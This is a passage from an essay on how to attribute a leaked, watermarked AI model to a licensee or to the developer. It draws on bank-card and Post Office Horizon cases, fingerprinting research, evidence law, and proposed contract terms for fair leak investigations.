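6. Examine both sides' systems. One team of experts covers the same period on both sides and looks for the same things. If the team copies the laptops of licensee 17's administrators, it also copies those of the 11 support engineers who share a login.

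7. State a graded conclusion. The arbiter chooses the strongest statement that the evidence supports and explains what a stronger one would need.

Developers will probably find step six the hardest to accept, because it treats the victim of a theft as a suspect. But nobody knows yet whether licensee 17 is a victim too.

### Wording for three findings

A mark finding concerns only the file:

> The leaked file carries the mark that the developer assigned to licensee 17 for version 2.2. This does not show whose systems the file came from.

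An accusation against licensee 17 requires an independent reading of the mark with controls, a register entry that licensee 17 countersigned at delivery, and a check that nobody moved the mark from another model. The arbiter should call the file "licensee 17's copy" only if its hash matches that of the delivered file, because a copy the developer remakes carries the same mark.

A custody finding goes further:

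> The file probably leaked from licensee 17's custody, but this does not mean that licensee 17 or anyone who works for it released the file.

To find that the leak probably came through licensee 17, the arbiter needs the developer's custody list, the examination of both sides, and some evidence that is more probable if the leak came through the licensee than if it did not. "Probably" should mean that the licensee's custody is the more likely source at every leak rate the arbiter considers reasonable. The finding would also be true if an intruder had taken the file from licensee 17's servers.

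A release finding names somebody:

> [Name] copied the file from licensee 17's server on 2 June and posted it on 4 June.

To find that a particular person released the file, the arbiter needs evidence of what that person did, such as a transfer record together with the file on their own computer, or an admission. A log entry under their account is not enough, because somebody may have stolen the password. To find that the company itself released the file, the arbiter needs evidence that a person with authority ordered or approved it. Whether the company has to pay for an employee's act is a separate question, which the contract should settle.

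The arbiter must also be free to find that the evidence does not show which side the file leaked from, or that the file probably leaked while in the developer's custody.

In the original inventory, the support engineers' shared login leaves no trace, so the match alone would support only a mark finding. If the experts then discovered that licensee 17's network had sent 140 gigabytes to an outside storage service two days before the post, that would probably justify a custody finding. A release finding may follow if the storage account belongs to one of licensee 17's administrators and the leaked file is on that person's home computer.

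In these terms, Mistral's chief executive made a release finding about Miqu, without a name, but published no evidence for even a mark finding.

### R v Munden

John Munden, a police constable, came home from a holiday in Greece and found six withdrawals from his account, totalling £460, that he did not remember making. He complained to the Halifax Building Society, which had him prosecuted for attempting to obtain money by deception. In February 1994 a magistrates' court convicted him.

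Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who became the defence's expert during the trial, describes the Halifax's evidence in *Liability and Computer Security*. The manager who testified about the computer system had written it 20 years earlier and still ran it. He had looked at the logs only after the trial began, under pressure from the defence, and had seen nothing wrong. Nobody had investigated the 150 to 200 other transactions in dispute. Programmers changed the live software as often as twice a week, and the Halifax had no quality assurance function.

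Anderson reported on the appeal in emails that Moss (1994) forwarded to colleagues in *Request for IBM mainframe programmer*. The Halifax had bought a report from its auditors, who argued that controls were in place against every fraud they could think of, so Munden must have made the withdrawals. The defence then won an order giving Anderson access to the Halifax's systems, records and procedures. He thought it 80% likely that the Halifax would refuse to comply and that the appeal would succeed. By then, Munden had been suspended from his job and had suffered a burst ulcer. He was eventually cleared on appeal.

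These accounts come from one side's expert, but their main facts are specific, and several came out in open court. A developer would repeat the auditors' reasoning if it argued that its access controls rule out an insider and that licensee 17 must therefore be the source. In both cases the accuser runs the system, inspects it and treats the existence of a control as proof that the control worked.

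The analogy fails in one important respect, because a disputed withdrawal may be a computer error with no thief, whereas a leaked model has certainly left somebody's systems. Most licensees can also afford an expert from the start, but Munden depended on legal aid, which according to Anderson might pay about half of an expert's invoice, a year late.

### The Horizon judgment

The Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its British branches in 2000, and Fujitsu ran it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who managed the branch responsible, and courts convicted some subpostmasters. In July 2016 the Post Office's solicitors were still writing that human error or dishonesty in the branches was the most likely cause of the shortfalls.

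Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, decided otherwise after a High Court trial. He found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. A Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. For many years, everyone in one support unit had a powerful access role that, according to Fujitsu's own documents, they were not supposed to have. Fujitsu kept no log of its privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the log showed only when they logged on and off. Fraser concluded that the versions of Horizon used before 2017 had posed a "material risk" of causing shortfalls.

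Of the three precedents, this one is the closest to a leaked model. A transaction inserted in a subpostmaster's name is like a remade copy with licensee 17's mark, and Fujitsu's logs were little better than the support engineers' shared login. Subpostmasters could see their own transactions for only 42 days at first, later 60, and Fraser found that they needed the Post Office's cooperation to identify the cause of a shortfall. Licensee 17 can't investigate alone either, because it can't learn from its own servers who ran the marking code.

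But much of the trial was about bugs, which altered accounts without anyone intending it. A bug might expose a storage folder, but somebody still has to copy a model and post it. The judgment also established what could happen in the system, not what had happened in a particular branch. *Post Office Board Subcommittee Group Litigation Update* (Foat and Williams, 2019), a paper for the Post Office's board, reported a barrister's preliminary view that the judgment might therefore not give convicted postmasters immediate grounds to appeal. Each case would need its own review of what the Post Office had failed to disclose. Similarly, proving that a support engineer could have leaked licensee 17's copy doesn't prove that one did.

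The judgment also records that in July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point answer to a critic of Horizon. Later that day, a manager told the staff given the task to "stand down". Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for this instruction. To prevent a developer's managers from ending a leak investigation in the same way, the procedure needs an outsider who decides when it is over.

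### Job v Halifax

An accuser that controls the evidence is sometimes right, or at least has the better case. Alain Job, whose £2,100 dispute appeared earlier as an example of destroyed logs, sued his bank and lost in 2009.

The bank produced printouts showing that the chip on Job's card had authorised eight withdrawals. No one at the trial knew of a criminal who had cloned such a chip. The withdrawals came from two machines near Job's home that he had used before, and they stopped before he reported them. His barrister argued that the bank had to prove every step of the process. The judge disagreed, and inferred from the printouts and the circumstances that the real card and PIN had been used.

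He found that Job had made the withdrawals, authorised somebody to make them, or enabled somebody to make them through gross negligence, without deciding which. A similar finding about a leaked model would establish that the copy came from the licensee's custody, but not that the licensee released it.

The judge also noted that the bank had destroyed its more detailed records after 180 days, although the dispute had already begun. He warned that another court with less surrounding evidence might hold that against a bank, and he cautioned against assuming that a computer system is working properly.

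Job's barrister, Stephen Mason, later challenged the result with a mathematician. In *Chip & pin fallacies*, Mason and Porkess (2009) surveyed mathematics teachers and counted 42 fraudulent card transactions, 29 of which could not be explained by a lapse by the customer. They concluded that the banks' systems were less secure than the banks claimed. However, only 80 of 250 teachers replied, and one of the examples was an online order, which does not require a chip. The survey is a reason to doubt general assurances about security, but it provides little evidence about cash withdrawals with a chip and PIN.

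An arbiter can take from *Job* that circumstances may justify a custody finding even if nobody can reconstruct every step. But two of the bank's arguments would be much weaker for a model developer. The bank's expert said that a breach of the card keys would have affected many customers, not just Job. A thief at the developer might take one copy out of 40 and stop, so the absence of other leaks proves little. The bank also said that it did not store the card's unique key and could not generate it, whereas the model developer does store licensee 17's marking secret.

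### Evidence that the accuser could not have made

Cryptographers have tried to make accusations depend less on circumstances. In a 1996 paper, Birgit Pfitzmann applied the asymmetric idea to pay television. A broadcaster gives each subscriber a different key, and a subscriber who passes it on is called a traitor. When a key leaks under an asymmetric scheme, the broadcaster obtains information that is much better evidence because the broadcaster could not have produced it alone.

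Pfitzmann and Waidner compared two forms of trial. In a two-party trial, the merchant brings its proof to an arbiter, and the buyer doesn't need to take part. In a three-party trial, the buyer must also take part, using secret information from the purchase. The buyer may have died or forgotten the password to that information. A buyer who does take part may reveal a little more of the information at each trial. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000), in *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-repudiation*, add that a company may dissolve without leaving the information to a successor, and that an accused buyer can claim, truthfully or not, to have lost it.

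The difference matters in practice because an old copy of a model can leak years after the licence ends. If licensee 17 has closed by then, nobody may be left to explain its logs. With the marks in use today, the developer has no proof sufficient by itself, so the arbiter should not treat a dissolved company's silence as an admission. Licensee 17 can protect itself by depositing its access records and the countersigned delivery hash with the escrow agent.

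Once the developer read the mark, an asymmetric proof would give it most of what it needs to show that the leaked copy had been in the licensee's custody. The proof would not show that the licensee released the copy, since somebody could have stolen it. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi also require the proof to refer to the exact terms of the purchase, because some redistribution may be legal. If the licence lets the licensee share the model with a subsidiary or contractor, the arbiter has to ask which copy leaked and whether the licence permitted that copy.

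Pfitzmann and Waidner were willing to consider weaker protection for merchants than for buyers, because they thought being wrongly found guilty was much worse than losing some revenue. A developer could reasonably dispute that comparison, since a model leak may cost far more than a leak of the music and pictures they had in mind. But licensee 17 may also lose most of its customers if it is falsely accused.

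### Five principles for systems that produce evidence

A developer that uses ordinary marks can still design its system with disputes in mind. Murdoch and Anderson derived five principles for doing this from failures in bank card systems.

| Principle | Application to marked weights |
|---|---|
| Retain the data and the keys needed to check it, in a form that the parties can disclose | Keep delivery hashes, logs and detection records while old copies can still leak. Give each licensee an unrelated secret |
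| Test the procedures for using the evidence | Hold a mock accusation with the experts and lawyers who would handle a real one |
| Publish an open description of the parts that everyone has to trust | Show licensees the marking program, the threat model and the list of people who can defeat it |
| Make sure that defeating the system does not also defeat the evidence | Keep the reserved prompts and the network records away from the marking staff |
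| Have independent experts review the forensic procedures regularly | Appoint a reviewer jointly and give them every report of a breach |

The unrelated secrets in the first row are a response to a problem in *Job*. The bank would not disclose the card's keys because it had derived them from a batch key, and other cards from the same batch were still in use. If the developer derives all 40 secrets from one seed, it will have the same excuse for refusing to let an expert check its work on licensee 17's mark.

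Designers often neglect the second principle because the cryptographic design looks complete. European lorries carry digital recorders that sign their records, but Murdoch and Anderson found that inspectors ignored the signatures, printed two copies of the log and sealed them in evidence bags. The developer may likewise discover during its mock accusation that nobody on the legal team can explain a Merkle proof.

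The third principle is easier to follow when fewer parts of the system have to be trusted. A British company that monitored offenders under curfew kept its logs only on an unreliable central system, and prosecutors had to drop cases in which the defence challenged the logs. Murdoch and Anderson would have preferred the base station in the offender's home to sign each entry. For marked weights, the hardware security module (HSM) can sign each use of a secret, so that nobody has to trust the developer's ordinary servers for that record.

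Murdoch and Anderson expected a financial regulator to appoint the reviewers in the fifth principle. Licensees would have to arrange this by contract.

Financial Cryptography objects that all this is expensive, because open specifications give opposing experts more to argue about, and that a procedure few people can afford resolves few disputes. Murdoch replied below the article that disputes are expensive because experts have to invent a procedure each time, and that agreeing on one would make disputes cheaper. His reply is persuasive for a developer whose 40 licensees share one contract and one marking program, since they can split the cost of one procedure.

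### When the licensee answers that the developer had the copy too

The developer has a strong reply to most of this. If the possibility that someone at the developer had access always excused the licensee, every real leaker would have a defence. A dishonest employee of licensee 17 could upload the model, and the licensee could then defeat the accusation by pointing to the 32 people at the developer.

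Something similar happened with cash machines. Anderson describes two prosecutions that failed after the defence demanded the bank's security documents and the bank refused to hand them over. He admits that this defence works whether or not the defendant is guilty, and that it worried detectives at Scotland Yard.

Some evidence from banking suggests that giving customers more protection does not lead to many false claims. In *Judd v Citibank*, a US court ruled that the bank could not claim its systems were infallible, because that placed an "unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. By Anderson's account, US banks afterwards had to refund a disputed electronic debit within 30 days unless they could prove attempted fraud. Dishonest claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers thought such a policy would be disastrous. A leaked model is worth far more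 than a cash withdrawal, so licensees have more to gain by lying, which makes the comparison only mildly reassuring.

The possibility that someone else had access to a marked model should not automatically excuse anybody. The developer should carry the burden of proof throughout, because it makes the accusation. The duty to produce the next piece of evidence can shift between the parties, and should depend on what each has shown about its custody of the model.

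| Custody evidence so far | Who has to answer next |
|---|---|
| A matching mark, with no account of the developer's copies | Developer |
| A full account, which includes a stored copy on a machine with a shared login | Developer, about that machine |
| Proof that the developer had no readable copy, and HSM counters that agree with the log | Licensee 17 |
| The same proof, but complete records from licensee 17 show no transfer | Developer, or the arbiter stops at a mark finding |
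| The same proof, and licensee 17 withholds logs that it had agreed to keep | Licensee 17, and the arbiter may draw a conclusion from the refusal |

In the third row, licensee 17 now has to do more than say that the developer might have made a copy. It has to point to something specific, such as an old backup that contains its marking secret, or open its own records. It does not have to prove its innocence or find the culprit.

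Under this rule, a licensee that did leak the model has a good defence only if the developer's custody was careless, so some guilty licensees will escape. The developer can reduce their number by deleting copies and separating its keys before delivery. Treating every match as proof would be worse, because at the invented rates of case A the developer would blame the wrong side about one time in three.

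### How courts treat computer evidence

The parties may end up in court with their own experts, under rules that differ between countries. In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The government restated this in its call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Baroness Kidron, who wants to end the presumption, told the House of Lords that it also applies in civil law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*.

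The presumption that a computer worked properly matters more for the developer's logs than for its detector, whose reading both sides may accept anyway. If the developer's log shows no export of licensee 17's copy, a court may start by assuming that the logging software worked. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. Licensee 17 therefore needs disclosure from the developer before it can use its right to challenge the log.

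Reform has been slow. One amendment published by UK Parliament would have reinstated section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 and required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. In a debate on 10 March 2026, Lord Beamish complained that the presumption was still in place. He asked the government to pursue changes through the procedural rules for both civil and criminal courts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

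In US federal courts, a party can authenticate a computer-generated result under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. If an expert interprets the result, the judge also decides under Rule 702 whether the expert had enough data, used reliable methods and applied them reliably. The developer would almost certainly need an expert to explain a marking scheme, and licensee 17 could use Rule 702 to challenge any step from the false-match rate to a claim about whose custody the file left.

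A proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 tests to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The text released for public comment in August 2025 exempts the output of simple scientific instruments (*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*). The advisory committee did not recommend action on the rule at its May 2026 meeting, though it revised the draft (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the rule for autumn 2026 and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

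Rule 707 would matter only if the developer filed a detector's report without a witness. Neither country's rules settle what a match proves when both sides could have had the copy. The parties can settle more of this themselves if they choose arbitration and say in the licence how evidence will be treated.

### Terms to agree before delivery

Licensee 17 is in the best position to negotiate before it accepts the file. After a leak, each side will judge every proposed procedure by whether it helps its own case.

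The developer should start by disclosing the inventory before the licence is signed, and update it each year. After a match, the developer might have five business days to produce its signed custody list, and licensee 17 would then have ten business days to produce its own. Outside lawyers and experts can read the sensitive parts under a duty of confidentiality. Financial Cryptography notes that courts and lawyers already handle secrets this way, so confidentiality is a poor excuse for showing nothing. The licence can also rule out any presumption that either side's computers were working correctly.

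The contract names the neutral examiner and attaches the test program, the pass mark and the wording of the three findings. It should also say who pays. The court ordered Job to pay more than £15,000 of the bank's costs over a claim for £2,100, and Mason and Porkess call the fear of such costs the most effective deterrent to suing a bank. The developer could pay for the first test, because it chose to make the accusation, and the arbiter could divide the later costs.

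Interim suspension needs narrow limits. Cutting off licensee 17 cannot bring back a file that is already public, but it could shut down a hospital's or a bank's service overnight. The main danger is that the next version will leak by the same route. If the developer finds licensee 17's mark in a leaked file, it could therefore be allowed to withhold new versions from that licensee for 30 days, and only the arbiter could extend that period. Licensee 17 would keep running the version it has unless the arbiter saw evidence of a continuing leak. During the same 30 days, the developer should suspend its own staff's access to licensee 17's secret, since the next version could also leak through them.

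Neither side should name the other in public until the arbiter reports. The developer can announce that a model has leaked without saying whose mark the file carries, and it must meet any legal duty to report the leak.

The licence should set out the consequences of each finding. A mark finding would lead only to the investigation and the short suspension. After a custody finding, licensee 17 could have to pay an agreed sum if the licence made it responsible for keeping the file safe, regardless of who took it. Termination for deliberate disclosure should require a release finding against licensee 17 itself.

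If the accusation is wrong, or the arbiter finds that the file probably leaked from the developer's custody, the developer should restore access, pay licensee 17's costs and losses, send a correction to everyone who received the accusation, and issue a new copy with a new secret. If the developer's liability were capped at one year's licence fee, a careless accusation would cost it little, so the contract needs a separate, higher cap for wrongful accusations.

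These duties have to continue after the dispute ends. Foat and Williams told the Post Office's board that it might have to inform convicted postmasters about Horizon's bugs and remote access to their accounts, years after some of the convictions. If the developer finds a forgotten backup of licensee 17's copy three years after the arbiter's decision, it should have to tell licensee 17 within days, and licensee 17 should be able to reopen the case.
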